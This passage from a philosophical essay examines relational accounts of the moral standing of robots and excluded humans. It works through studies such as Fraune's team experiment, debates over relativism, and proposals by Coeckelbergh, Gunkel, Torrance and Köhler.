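Jecker and Atuire allow exceptions. Given a choice between Klara and an unreformable Adolf Hitler or Slobodan Milošević, they would save Klara. In the original paper, they explain this by citing the two men's crimes and saying that factors other than moral status can be overriding. Gordon found the exception arbitrary because they did not extend it to killers with fewer victims. In their reply, Jecker and colleagues instead explain the choice by saying that highly sociable robots are persons and men who commit genocide are not.

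The new explanation counts against the ignored stranger, because on Jecker and Atuire's account a being can fail to be a person without killing anyone. Their example is Adam, an intelligent and sentient robot in Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me*. Adam reports one of his owners to the police for lying in court and gives away the money the household depends on. Jecker and Atuire say he is not a person, because he betrays the family and forms no close ties. By the same reasoning, a bitter recluse who has let down everyone he ever knew might not be a person either. If Klara takes priority over Hitler because only Klara is a person, she should take priority over the recluse too.

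They would probably resist this conclusion. They agree with the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye that we still owe certain conduct to a human being who is not a person. But this gives the recluse only some moral standing, and he needs more to take priority over Klara.

### When people spare the robot

People sometimes favour a robot over a human. Fraune (2020), in *Our Robots, Our Team*, tested this with 81 participants from a psychology course at New Mexico State University. An experimenter randomly assigned them to teams of two humans and two robots, which competed to guess the prices of things such as couches and watches. After each round, a player on the winning team gave all eight players a blast of noise, himself included. The noise levels in the main rounds ranged from 80 to 135 decibels. He could use each level only once, so he could not treat everyone the same.

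Forty-five participants played with humanoid Nao robots, which greeted them in English. The other 36 played with iRobot Creates, which have the same body as the Roomba vacuum cleaner and only beeped. The game was partly a pretence. A computer simulated the other players' guesses, each participant got to hand out noise four times, and nobody heard anything louder than 100 decibels.

Participants gave softer blasts to their own team than to the other team, and softer blasts to humans than to robots. Fraune measures these effects with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation that an effect accounts for once we set the other effects aside. Researchers often call a value above 0.14 large. The value was 0.589 for being on the same team and 0.181 for being human. Robot teammates also got softer blasts than human opponents, with a value of 0.235. This preference did not differ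 significantly between the two kinds of robot, one of which beeped and had the body of a vacuum cleaner.

The participants' other answers give us reason to doubt that they thought the robots mattered more. They liked robot teammates and human opponents about equally, and they felt less positive emotion towards the vacuum-shaped teammates than towards the human opponents. (*Ties That Bind* (Collins, Fraune and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier American research as finding that people both treated the robots better and had more positive attitudes towards them.) Fraune writes that participants considered robot teammates more able to feel than human opponents, but her table of average ratings shows the opposite, with 3.67 for the robots and 5.46 for the humans on a seven-point scale.

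The experimenter had also told participants that the noise was about as unpleasant for the robots as for people. Participants may therefore have believed they were favoring one sufferer over another, rather than putting an unfeeling object before a person. They gave softer blasts to robot teammates they found useful (a correlation of −0.33) or saw as part of the group (−0.26). These modest correlations suggest team loyalty more than a considered view about moral standing.

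A few minutes of noise is also very different from a choice between lives. The evidence from soldiers is mixed. Jecker and Atuire report that American forces readily sent bomb-disposal robots on dangerous missions in place of soldiers, even though such robots had been given medals and funerals. Fraune cites research in which squads that had bonded with such robots hesitated to send them into danger.

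So the ranking can occur in practice, at least when the stakes are low, but this does not make it right. The experimenter formed the teams at random, so a student who got a loud blast as an opponent could just as easily have been a teammate and got a softer one. If his standing depended on the other player's tie to him, the colour of his armband would determine how wrong it was to hurt him.

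## Whether the relational view is a form of relativism

If moral standing depended on ties, a student in Fraune's experiment would have one standing for his own team and another for the other team, but no standing that everyone had to respect. Critics think the relational view leads to results like this, and they call it relativism.

### Four claims called relativism

Suppose that people in a hill town think it is wrong to kill stray dogs, and people in a harbour town think it is fine. Someone who says that morality is "relative" here could mean any of these:

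- *Disagreement:* people in the two towns hold different moral opinions.
- *Circumstances:* killing strays is wrong in one town and permissible in the other because the facts differ, for example because only one of them has rabies.
- *Relative truth:* "killing strays is wrong" is true relative to one town's standards and false relative to the other's, and neither town is simply right.
- *No objective truth:* nothing makes any moral claim true or false independently of what people think and feel.

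The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines "descriptive moral relativism" as the claim that moral disagreements between societies are deep and widespread. People who believe in objective moral truth can accept this, just as astronomers accept that people have disagreed about the shape of the earth.

The claim about circumstances isn't relativism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* gives the example of lying. Most people think it is wrong to lie in court to avoid a fine, but right to lie to a madman to protect his intended victim. Both judgements can be true for everyone.

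Philosophers usually use "moral relativism" to mean the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a moral framework. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "slavery is unjust" is true relative to the framework of most Norwegians today and false relative to that of most white South Carolinians in the eighteenth century. Relativists add that nobody can prove either framework superior.

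One can deny objective truth without accepting relative truth. J. L. Mackie, for instance, thought that all moral claims were false, and other philosophers think that such claims express feelings and are neither true nor false.

Relativists disagree about whose standards apply when a Norwegian judges a slaveholder. Appraiser relativists use the standards of the person judging, and agent relativists use those of the person judged. So if the Norwegian is an appraiser relativist, she can truly say that the slaveholder acted unjustly, but she has to admit that he could truly deny it.

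### Relational principles that hold for everyone

"Relational" describes what a moral principle is about, while "relative" describes how it is true. The principle that parents owe their children care is about a relationship. But if it is true, it is true everywhere, and a father who rejects it is mistaken.

A principle about moral standing can work in the same way. Suppose that R, the way of relating to a being that gives it standing, is loving it. The principle would be:

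For any being *x*, if somebody loves *x*, then anyone who mistreats *x* without good reason wrongs it.

Whether anybody loves a particular dog is a matter of fact, though it may be hard to find out. If the principle is true and somebody loves the dog, a stranger who says that nobody can wrong the dog is mistaken, whatever people in his community think.

*Thinking unwise* (Barrow, 2022) reports that Gunkel defends the word "relative" by pointing to its respectable use in physics. The comparison supports a relational view better than a relativist one. If a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train travelling at 100, his speed is 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Observers on the train and on the platform can agree on both figures, and no further question about his real speed remains. In ethics, however, a question remains after we have described all the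 relationships. Even if we agree that a dog is dear to one family and a nuisance to another, a passer-by still needs to know whether he may throw a stone at it.

The exclusion objection is an argument that the relational view, understood as a principle that is either true or false for everyone, is false. It therefore does not depend on the view being relativist. In one respect, a universal relational principle has worse implications for outcasts than relativism does. If people get their standing from their neighbours' recognition, then a medieval outcast whose neighbours refused it had none, and a historian today has to agree. An appraiser relativist could apply her own standards and say that his neighbours wronged him.

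### When relativism does follow

Suppose two villages share a goat. People in the upper village believe that an animal has moral standing once somebody feeds it, while people in the lower village believe that it has standing only once somebody names it. People from both villages feed the goat, but nobody has named it. If being fed is the relation that confers standing, the goat has standing and the lower village is wrong. If being named is, the goat has no standing yet and the upper village is wrong. Neither answer is relativist, because one village is wrong in either case.

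Now suppose that each village settles for itself what counts as R. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A being has standing if a village relates to it in the way that this village counts as conferring standing, and lacks standing if a village does not.
2. The upper village relates to the goat in the way it counts, and the lower village does not.
3. So the goat both has standing and lacks it.

A relationalist has to avoid this contradiction. She could say that one village's criterion is correct, but then she needs a reason that does not come from that village. She could say that one village's recognition is enough to bind everyone, but then Müller's pencil-worshippers could give pencils a standing that the rest of us must respect. Or she could accept relativism and say that the goat has standing for the upper village but not for the lower one.

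Gunkel and Coeckelbergh praise their approach for its "situational flexibility" and attention to context, which fits the harmless claim about circumstances and which most objectivists would also welcome. *Towards a social-relational approach* locates moral significance in the relation between a person and an object rather than in either of them alone. This too could be a universal principle. But Coeckelbergh adds in the same work that social relations shape how the object appears to the person, and he and Gunkel reject criteria that are fixed in advance. If only a community's own practices determine which relations matter, relativism is hard to avoid.

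### Müller's charge

Müller claims that the relational turn "is a relativist account of moral status" and complains that its supporters never say so. He thinks it follows that nobody can respond to a being in the wrong way, that no view about standing is better than another, that there is no moral progress, and that we can find out who has standing by looking up what we have made.

Some of this is too strong. If a thing counts whenever I care about it, I can hardly be wrong about whether it counts, but a community that sets its own standards can still misapply them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a relativist can hold that moral truth for a society is whatever its fundamental standards imply, even if its members have not noticed. Suppose the upper village also holds that anyone who shares its bread counts, yet its people treat the shepherds who eat with them every winter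 as if they don't count. By their own standard, the villagers are wrong about the shepherds, though they cannot be wrong about the bread rule itself or about a traveller who has never eaten with them.

This also gives relativists a limited account of moral progress. The Stanford entry suggests that a relativist could explain the abolition of slavery in the United States as people coming to accept what their existing values already implied. If the villagers notice that the shepherds eat their bread and begin to respect them, they make this kind of progress. But if they drop the bread rule and decide that anyone who can suffer counts, a relativist can describe this only as a change, because relativism provides no further standard that ranks the new rule above the old one.

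Müller fairly points out that if settled practice determines who has standing for us, we could find out whether we can wrong a lobster by thoroughly surveying our customs. But most people who wonder about lobsters want to know whether our customs are right.

He also argues that relativism weakens the case for robots. Someone can reply that robots have no moral status "for me/us", and a relativist has no grounds to criticise that reply. Gunkel wants people to reconsider the standing of machines, but on a relativist reading, someone who refuses need not be making a mistake.

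Finally, Müller asks supporters of the relational view whether sentences such as "This robot is a moral patient" (a being whom others can wrong) are true or false at all. Coeckelbergh's idea that people declare moral status suggests that such sentences may be neither. His view would then deny objective truth without being relativist in the strict sense.

### Boomer at the depot

Barrow develops the charge for individuals rather than communities. Soldiers gave a military robot called Boomer two medals and a funeral, though other robots of the same model would not have received them. Barrow imagines people who never knew the robot joking that Boomer is one of many just like it.

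To see why the disagreement matters, suppose Boomer had arrived at a distant depot damaged but repairable. A technician can either repair it or strip it for parts that would get two other robots working. The soldiers say that stripping it would wrong Boomer. The depot manager says it is equipment. The technician has never met the soldiers and has no feelings about the robot.

If the soldiers' attachment is enough to give Boomer standing, the technician has a direct duty to a machine that means nothing to him. The manager is then wrong to call it mere equipment, and the view is not relativist. But the soldiers can then impose duties on everyone by growing fond of something, a power Müller found absurd in the case of his pencils.

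Alternatively, each person's own relationships might determine what that person owes Boomer. The soldiers would then wrong Boomer by stripping it, but the technician would not. This is how Barrow understands Gunkel's case-by-case approach. On this reading, the soldiers can truthfully tell the technician that he will upset them, but not that he will wrong Boomer. Barrow raises the same problem about Jibo, a family robot whose makers advertised it as something between a thing and a family member. On what grounds could a relationalist condemn a visitor who mistreats Jibo but has no tie to it or the family?

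The relationalist might appeal instead to the group's practices. But the soldiers belong both to a squad that honours Boomer and to an army that, we may suppose, lists it as equipment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this as a general difficulty for relativists, since people belong to many groups with conflicting values and there is no objective way to determine which group's values apply. Telling the technician that standing depends on practices doesn't help him decide which group's practices bind him.

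Barrow goes a little too far in concluding that the relational view collapses into "extreme meta-ethical relativism" and cannot guide action. Barrow defines this relativism as the view that no moral judgements or standards are objectively true or false, but a relationalist could hold as an objective principle that everyone should honour his own relationships. This principle would also guide the technician, by permitting him to strip the robot. It could not settle his dispute with the soldiers, because it would give him and them different answers, and both answers would be correct. It also gives him no guidance on whether to spend an evening with the soldiers first, even though he might come to share their attachment.

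The properties view gives the technician a simpler answer. If Boomer feels nothing, the technician has at most an indirect duty, owed to the grieving soldiers.

### The reply from pluralism and perspectivism

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that the charge depends on a narrow and culturally specific idea of what "relative" means. They quote the rhetoric scholar Robert Scott, who wrote in 1967 that a society without standards would be no society at all. For Scott, relativism means that "standards have to be established cooperatively and renewed repeatedly". Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also borrow the term "ethical pluralism" from Charles Ess, who describes it as combining "shared norms and their diverse interpretations" in different cultures and times. In *East-West Perspectives on Privacy, Ethical Pluralism and Global Information Ethics*, Ess presents it as a middle ground between imposing one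 culture's ethics on everyone and letting ethics split into unconnected local codes.

Their remaining source is perspectivism, the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro's term for an idea he finds in Amerindian traditions. A cultural relativist usually assumes that there is one natural world, which different cultures describe differently. According to the Enciclopédia de Antropologia's *amerindian perspectivism*, perspectivists hold that a different world forms around each subject. On this view, subjects have different points of view because their bodies differ, although their souls are continuous with one another. A common example is that jaguars see themselves as people and see blood as beer. Viveiros de Castro concludes that "the truth of the relative is the relation", and the philosopher Rosi Braidotti calls perspectivism "the antidote to relativism".

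These ideas make a better reply together than any of them does alone. Nobody has judged moral standing from outside every language, body and way of life, so critics who demand such a standpoint are asking for something they lack themselves. But people still have standards and hold one another to them. A man who announces that his neighbour no longer counts does not change his neighbour's standing, because the standard was never his alone. People can also revise their standards after listening to those who see things differently. And if they know they made the standards, they have to take responsibility for the results and can't blame God or nature.

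This reply answers the crudest version of the "anything goes" objection, because one person's whim does not settle who has standing, and people who disagree have a reason to talk rather than simply keep their own views. It works less well when the people who make the standards agree with one another but are wrong.

### Does pluralism need a shared criterion?

Mosakas objects that Gunkel quotes several authors on pluralism but never explains how it fits his own view. Philosophers who call themselves pluralists usually believe in several basic values, such as liberty and equality, that cannot be reduced to one, but Gunkel rejects the idea that any values or properties come before our relationships. Barrow repeats the objection and adds that any criterion Gunkel gave for ranking responses would be the kind of central standard he criticises.

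Mosakas grants that there are positions between extreme relativism and moral absolutism, but he sees none between extreme relativism and what he calls moral centrism, the view that at least one central criterion for moral evaluation is valid. The criterion can be quite abstract. For example, two cultures might agree that life should be valued while disagreeing about whether animals' lives count, or even about whether ritual sacrifice is a way of valuing life.

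Mosakas is right that there is no middle position, since either at least one criterion holds for everyone or none does. But centrism, so defined, requires only one such criterion, and a relationalist could accept it with the criterion "whatever somebody loves has standing". Mosakas's argument therefore does not refute relational accounts in general. It forces Gunkel and Coeckelbergh either to state a relational criterion that holds for everyone, which exposes them directly to the exclusion objection, or to admit that they have no criterion with which to correct a society that disagrees with them.

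Some philosophers have tried to combine relativism with limits of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Wong believes that more than one morality can be true, but that every true morality must promote social cooperation and allow individuals to flourish. Philippa Foot thought that some moral disagreements have no objective answer, but that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was objectively wrong. Foot can condemn the Nazis because, on her view, their society's standards did not determine whether their actions were wrong. If Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want a real middle ground, they could adopt a position like hers, but they would have to say what the limits are and why they hold.

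### A valley that agrees to exclude

Suppose the people of five villages meet every spring to debate and renew their common rules. Each time, they unanimously agree that the people who live in the nearby marsh do not count morally, so anyone may drive them off and take their fish.

The rule fits Scott's description, since the villagers establish it cooperatively and renew it repeatedly. An obvious complaint is that the marsh people, who are the weaker party, had no chance to agree to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related problem for moralities based on agreement. If a few members of a society have great power over the others, it may be prudent for the weaker ones to agree, but it isn't clear that the agreement has any moral authority.

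If standards are cooperative only when everyone they affect can take part, the villagers must already know who counts before they can know whose cooperation they need. Their rules affect their cattle and ploughs as well as people. Babies and cattle cannot take part in the meeting, so somebody would have to speak for them, and we would have to explain why nobody needs to speak for the ploughs.

Coeckelbergh's pragmatism runs into the same difficulty. He sees moral status as a problem for people to resolve in a social situation rather than as part of an eternal realm of values. This is a sensible approach to many disputes, but when the villagers drive the marsh people off, they solve their own problem and make the marsh people's worse. If we say the solution failed because the marsh people are now hungry, we are already treating them as people who matter.

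Ess's pluralism may not do better, even if the villagers share a norm with us. Suppose they agree that one must respect people, but they take "people" to mean only those whose grandparents came to the spring meeting. If this is one of the interpretations that pluralists accept, pluralism permits the exclusion. If it breaks the norm, then the norm already covers the marsh people, whatever the villagers say.

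This difficulty is especially serious for questions about moral standing. David Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, considers the idea that societies often share values but apply them differently because their conditions differ. Relativists reply that this cannot explain some disagreements, such as those over eating animals and the moral status of the foetus. Both disagreements concern standing, and a shared rule against killing does not settle whom the rule protects.

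P. H. Wong, in *What Should We Share?*, also criticises Ess's formula, arguing that "shared norms, different interpretations" is untenable as an aim for a cross-cultural ethics of information. He accepts "shared norms, different justifications" only with qualifications. A Buddhist and a Kantian could agree that the marsh people count and give different reasons for it, which would be a genuine and attractive pluralism. But that pluralism requires agreement about who counts, which the villagers do not have.

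Perspectivism gives the best result. The marsh people see the valley from the marsh whether or not anyone in the villages cares. Braidotti's method is to respect the viewpoints of people in different positions and to notice how much power each has. By that standard, the villagers are wrong to ignore the marsh people, even if all five villages agree.

But this verdict depends on two claims that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh are reluctant to accept. The first is that one should respect other points of view, and that this norm applies in the valley even though the villagers reject it. Perspectivism alone does not imply this norm, because a hunter can grant that a jaguar has a point of view and still shoot it. The second is that the marsh people have a point of view to respect. This is a feature of theirs, even if their surroundings shape it, and a vacuum cleaner presumably lacks it. So perspectivism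 protects the marsh people by attributing to them something very like the properties that the relational view was supposed to replace.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say their position allows them to criticise "hegemonic forms of exclusion and abuse". People once had a similar hope that relativism would support tolerance. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association objected to a universal declaration of human rights, partly because it distrusted Western claims to moral superiority. Its statement, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, said that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom". That principle would not help someone whose society defines him as a slave. The Stanford entry points out that, if moral truth varies between societies, "people ought to be tolerant" may be false in some of them. Likewise, "people ought not to exclude others" may be false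 in the valley.

### Torrance on getting standing wrong

According to Torrance's realism about consciousness and moral standing, a whole society can be wrong about them. The villagers' agreement is then at most evidence, and in this case bad evidence, about the marsh people's standing.

Relationalists often stress how hard it is to know what others experience. Torrance replies that a question can be hard to answer and still have an answer. Astronomers may disagree about what would prove that a distant planet has life, but their disagreement does not affect whether it does. In the same way, whether a robot feels pain does not depend on what we decide or how convincingly it behaves.

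Torrance also imagines a convention of intelligent robots, held on the 500th anniversary of Alan Turing's birth, where the delegates debate whether human beings are conscious. Some say that there is no fact of the matter. He expects that nearly any human listening would disagree, since few things are more certain to us than that we have experiences. He concludes that we should also accept that there is a fact of the matter about whether robots are conscious.

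This argument for realism about consciousness is persuasive, but realism about moral standing needs a further step. The villagers may know that the marsh people go hungry and deny only that their hunger matters. Torrance connects the two questions by arguing that experience is often pleasant or unpleasant, so a life can go well or badly for the one who lives it, and that ethics is centrally concerned with how our actions affect such lives. He acknowledges that some people are realists about pain but not about morality. They could say that the villagers are cruel by our standards, but not that the villagers are mistaken.

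Torrance concedes to defenders of the relational view that we learn to talk about pain and fear by living with other people, and that machines are already changing what we count as social life. But he adds that our social lives also depend on our needs, bodies and feelings, which give them much of their point and were not all created by society.

Torrance also points out that mistakes in either direction could do serious harm. A society that wrongly believed vast numbers of robots could suffer might give them resources that human beings need, while one that wrongly believed they could not suffer might torment them on an enormous scale.

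The hardest cases are machines that are socially fluent but physically very unlike us. For these, Torrance proposes investigating eleven conditions, including a brain-like structure, a life history that includes something like infancy, signs of needs and aversions, and an ability to report on one's own consciousness. Another condition is that the machine interacts fluently with people in many situations, so relationships count as evidence in his account. He admits that scientists will disagree about what belongs on the list and how much weight each item deserves.

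The valley is a harder test if the marsh people eventually come to the spring meeting. After generations of hearing that they do not count, they believe it, and they vote for the rule with everybody else. Everyone the rule excludes has now taken part, and no one in the community disagrees. The marsh people's children are still hungry when the villagers take the fish. If Torrance is right, the villagers still wrong the marsh people, who are mistaken about their own standing.

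## Attempts to limit which relations confer standing

Everyone in the valley, including the marsh people themselves, now agrees that the marsh people have no moral standing. A relationalist who thinks they are all wrong has to say which relations confer standing and why this agreement is not one of them. Relationalists have proposed several such limits, and the valley is a hard test for them because nobody there objects to the exclusion.

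### Standing as a social fact

In 2023 Coeckelbergh set out a "performative" account of moral standing, starting from J. L. Austin's observation that people use some sentences to do things rather than to describe them. For example, a bride speaks her wedding vows to get married. John Searle later used this idea to explain institutions. A twenty-dollar note is worth twenty dollars because people collectively treat it that way, not because of its physical properties. In Searle's formula, X counts as Y in context C.

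Coeckelbergh suggests that beings can get moral standing in a similar way:

1. People declare that beings of some kind have standing, for instance in a charter of rights.
2. Enough other people accept the declaration.
3. The standing is then a social fact, and anyone can appeal to it when someone ignores it.
4. People maintain it by repeating the words and acting on them.

The idea that repetition is needed comes from Judith Butler, who argued that people create gender by repeatedly acting it out. Coeckelbergh's main example is human rights. On his view, someone who says that refugees have human rights is describing them and also helping to give them those rights.

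On this account, no individual can confer or remove moral standing alone. A man who decides that his neighbour has no standing does not remove it, just as shops still accept twenty-dollar notes if he decides they are worthless. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh use this stability to answer the charge that on their view anything goes. It also means that Müller cannot give his pencils standing just by being fond of them.

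In the valley, however, the exclusion of the marsh people is a social fact. The villagers proclaim it every spring and act on it whenever they take the fish. A villager who privately believes that the marsh people count is in the same position as the man with the banknotes. So the stability of social facts protects those who already have standing and makes it harder for anyone else to get it.

Coeckelbergh acknowledges that a majority can be wrong, but it is not clear how his account allows for this. He distinguishes two versions of it. On the strong version, moral standing consists entirely of social facts that people create by speaking and acting, so the villagers cannot be wrong about their basic rule. On the weak version, declarations explain only what status a being has in a society, and whether the being matters morally is a further question. The villagers can then be wrong, but declarations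 only ascribe moral standing and no longer confer it.

Coeckelbergh finds the weak version tempting but unstable. He argues that because we know about moral standing only through language, it is hard to see how language could shape social status and leave moral standing untouched. But knowing about something only through language does not show that language creates it. Astronomers need words and numbers to say how far away the moon is, but the distance itself does not depend on language.

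He also accepts that his account may involve cultural relativism, though not the individual kind in which each person decides for himself. He concedes less in his 2025 chapter with Gunkel, where they write that the relational view does not endorse relativism as people usually define it. The earlier admission fits the strong version better, because if standing is only a social fact, it varies from one society to another, as currencies do.

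### What a reformer could do

Suppose a woman from one of the villages wants to end the rule. Butler's point about repetition helps her, because the villagers can keep the marsh people out only by continuing to treat them as nobody. She can greet them by name, pay for their fish and stay silent when everyone else recites the rule. If enough people do the same, the social fact of their exclusion will weaken. This is the performative account's most useful practical lesson, and someone who believes the marsh people had standing all along can use it too.

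She can also argue from Coeckelbergh's pragmatism, which rules out appeals to eternal truths. If an elder tells her that the marsh people have been nobody since the world began, she can reply that the villagers made this rule at a meeting and can repeal it at the next one. She might also propose letting the marsh people keep their fish for one season as a trial.

But pragmatists start from a problem, and most people in the valley do not think they have one. The villagers eat well, and the marsh people have stopped protesting. She may have to make trouble before anyone sees a problem. The trial would not settle the dispute either, because she and the elder would disagree about how much the marsh children's extra meals count.

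Critics of the performative account point out that a declaration normally creates a status only if a convention gives the speaker the authority to make it. A passer-by cannot marry a couple by saying the words a registrar would say. Nobody holds an office that allows them to declare who matters morally. If the woman stands up at the spring meeting and declares that the marsh people have standing, she is at most making a proposal, which creates nothing until the others accept it.

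She has to give her listeners reasons to accept it. Coeckelbergh's example of effective speech is Singer's book *Animal Liberation*, which argued that animals have standing because they can suffer, and changed how many people treat them. The critics reply that the book had this effect because Singer made a convincing case. Other philosophers of the time with just as much authority, such as R. G. Frey, argued that animals have no standing. If she follows Singer's example, she will talk about the children's hunger, and her listeners will want to know whether what she says is true.

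### Power and violence

Other relationalists agree that Coeckelbergh's view is relativist and think it goes wrong by neglecting power. To correct this, they draw on Hannah Arendt and Michel Foucault. They take power to be an attempt to control a situation, which happens between people rather than being something that kings or companies own. On this view, a landlord who threatens to raise a tenant's rent exercises power over her only as long as she can resist, for example by arguing, organising with her neighbours or moving out. Once she has no way to resist, his control counts as violence instead.

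Violence in this sense is the destruction or severe restriction of someone's potential to act otherwise, and it does not require blows. Foucault's example is a slave in chains, over whom the master no longer has power because the slave cannot resist at all. On this proposal, we can condemn a relation if it is violent, if it grew out of violence or if it prepares the way for more. We can also discover that a relation is violent when it does not look that way, as when a marriage seems peaceful because one partner gave up objecting years ago.

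The proposal handles the valley case much better than the performative account does. The first marsh people who resisted lost their boats, and their grandchildren learned not to try. The grandchildren's vote for the rule does not amount to consent, because they have never had a real chance to vote against it. The proposal takes the history of a relation into account, so the vote does not excuse the villagers. Critics can also fault the villagers before the villagers recognise the marsh people, since whether someone can resist is a question of fact.

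But calling the relation violent may presuppose that the marsh people already count. Taken literally, the definition makes a dam violent, because it destroys a river's potential to flow elsewhere. It also makes a gardener violent for tying a vine to a wall. A defender will say that the river and the vine could never resist, in the sense of acting against someone else's attempt to control them. That is a fair reply, but it means that only beings with something like a will can suffer violence. The marsh people have wills whether or not anyone in the villages cares, so the account now uses a property of theirs to distinguish violence from the ordinary handling of objects.

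This requirement is difficult to apply to babies. A newborn cannot resist being fed or neglected. If every relation in which one side cannot resist is violent, then feeding her is violent, but if violence has to destroy an ability to resist that she already had, then neglecting her is not violent. A defender could say that neglect limits what the baby will be able to do later, while feeding her expands it. This works for most babies, but it does not explain why we would wrong a dying newborn by leaving her in pain, since she has no later abilities to protect.

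Some restrictions are also justified. Suppose a marsh man attacks a village child, and the villagers tie him up until he is calm. They have taken away his ability to resist, and most of us would say they were right to. The obvious reason why they may tie him up but may not starve his family is that tying him up protects the child, while his family is doing no harm. That reason assumes that the child and the man's family both matter.

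The supporters of this proposal apply it to someone who has sex with a robot that signals refusal. They do not think existing robots are conscious, but they condemn the act because it is modelled on the rape of human beings and may affect how people treat one another. This criticism is plausible, but it concerns past and future human victims, so it supports at most an indirect duty. We can call the act violent on these grounds only because we already think that people have moral standing.

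A relationalist might answer that being under someone's control itself gives a being a claim on that person. The villagers would then owe the marsh people something because they dominate them, even if they refuse to recognise them. According to Sætra's *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, the philosopher Clare Palmer similarly argues that responsibilities come more from our actual interactions with others than from abstract ideas about how humans in general are connected to them.

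This idea is genuinely relational and deserves more attention than the performative account. But people also control vacuum cleaners, so the relationalist has to restrict it to beings who can lose something by being controlled. She also has to say that those who control others must answer to them even in the valley, where nobody believes this. Supporters of the proposal about violence concede that it may not settle what grounds moral concern. They claim only that it lets a relationalist call some relations wrong.

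### Suitable observers

Another approach limits whose responses count. Köhler does this by comparing standing to colour and asking how suitable observers would respond under suitable conditions. To settle the standing of robots without answering hard questions about minds, we would need a test that we can apply without knowing whether a thing has a mind, and that gives plausible results without any assumptions about minds. He argues that the relational view cannot meet both requirements.

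His main real-life example is Robovie, the robot that protested at being put in a closet. People who watch videos of the experiment may still feel sorry for Robovie after learning that a human operator controlled it, even though they no longer think it deserves moral consideration. Their judgement about its standing therefore changes with their beliefs about its mind, even when their feelings do not.

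Köhler finds the same pattern in two thought experiments from the philosophy of mind. In one, a creature behaves exactly like a particular person because a chip inside it lists a response to everything that could happen to that person. If a boulder is about to crush either the person or this "Blockhead" twin, we should clearly save the person.

In the other, everybody on earth does the job of a single brain cell, phoning other people according to a list of instructions, and the whole network controls a robot body. Someone who thinks this "Global Brain" has no mind will happily switch it off to save a human being. Someone who comes to believe that it has a mind like ours will find the choice agonising. Nothing about how the network behaves has changed. Köhler's argument from these cases runs roughly as follows:

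1. When people conclude that something has no mind, they stop thinking that it has moral standing.
2. The best explanation is that much of our moral regard depends on our ability to read minds, and that in these cases the ability has misfired.
3. So the suitable conditions must exclude such misfires.
4. We cannot tell when mindreading misfires without knowing something about which things have minds.

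He does not assume that only beings with minds can have standing. Someone might feel a special kind of regard for a magnificent oak, and since this does not involve reading the oak's mind, the condition does not rule it out. But he thinks regard for robots does depend on mindreading. The humanoid robot Sophia impresses people until they learn it is little more than a chatbot with a face. He also distinguishes moral regard from other ways of caring. His wedding ring means far more to him than an identical ring would, but it does not matter for its own sake.

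Köhler holds that standing depends only on the responses people would have after "fair engagement", which is honest and free of misconceptions that unduly interfere. If people's actual responses determined standing, slave owners could remove their slaves' standing, at least as far as the owners were concerned, by hardening themselves to the slaves' suffering. Köhler finds this implausible. He thinks it plausible that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel would accept this restriction.

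With this condition, the colour model gives the right answer in the valley case. A traveller who spent a winter in the marsh without prejudice would come to feel for the people there, and this is why they have standing, even if no such traveller ever comes. The villagers and the marsh people can therefore all be mistaken about whether the marsh people have standing.

The villagers will probably say that eating the marsh people's food and learning their songs has made the traveller too fond of them to think clearly. To answer this, a relationalist needs to explain why her winter with the marsh people removed a distortion from her judgement instead of introducing one. If the relationalist counts an influence as undue whenever it leads to the wrong answer about who has standing, the account is circular. Köhler admits that avoiding this circle will be quite a challenge, and he leaves it to the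 relationalists.

An experiment by Kate Darling shows why it is difficult to limit which relations confer standing. *Why Care About Robots?* (2018) reports that participants hesitated significantly more to strike a robot if it had a personal name or a backstory that made it seem alive. The name presumably distorted their judgement. But if a villager hesitated to strike a marsh child once he learned her name, we would say that the name had improved his judgement. The name causes hesitation in both cases, so we cannot tell from the hesitation alone whether the name's influence is undue. We can tell the cases apart because the blow would hurt the child, and there is no reason to think it would hurt the robot.

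Requiring the observer to read minds accurately is not enough either. A torturer may understand exactly how frightened his victim is, and enjoy it. The villagers may know how hungry the marsh children are and not care. The relationalist can also require the observer to be decent. The villagers will agree, but they think a decent person worries only about hungry villagers. To correct them, the relationalist has to say that a decent observer responds to hunger whoever feels it. That amounts to saying the marsh children's hunger matters, so the observer's response is no longer what makes it matter.

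### Machines built to draw a response

Robovie misled children in an experiment. *Dangerous liaisons* argues that social AI makes such mistakes more likely because it displays traits and imitates forms of interaction that we rightly take seriously in people and animals. If people's responses to social AI conferred standing, a company could give its product standing by learning which expressions and tones of voice make customers feel protective. This is a good reason to want the "further normative grounds" that the article calls for.

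According to the article, social AI also causes trouble for accounts that base human moral status on traits. A machine can display sadness as well as invite sympathy, and it may be very hard to find out whether it feels any sadness. But on these accounts, having a trait at least differs from displaying it. A relationalist who draws the same distinction needs to explain what, besides our response, makes a display genuine.

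Design can also prevent responses. The villagers could build a high bank along the edge of the marsh so that nobody hears the children crying. If standing depended on people's actual responses, building the bank would reduce the children's standing.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* proposes practical safeguards, including relational impact assessments, which it tries out on a companion AI system already in use, and protocols for giving AI systems graduated moral consideration. It does not claim that current systems are conscious. Impact assessments could be worth having for the users' sake alone. Graduated consideration is more difficult because someone has to decide what the grades measure. If they measured only how attached people were to a system, a manufacturer could raise its product's grade by making it more endearing.

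Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, propose a criterion that may be harder to exploit, basing a social robot's moral status on how irreplaceable it is in a network of social relations. They assess this by how embedded the robot is in people's interactions, how much people depend on what it does, and how strong their emotional connection to it is. A robot that charmed someone only briefly would presumably score low on the first two measures.

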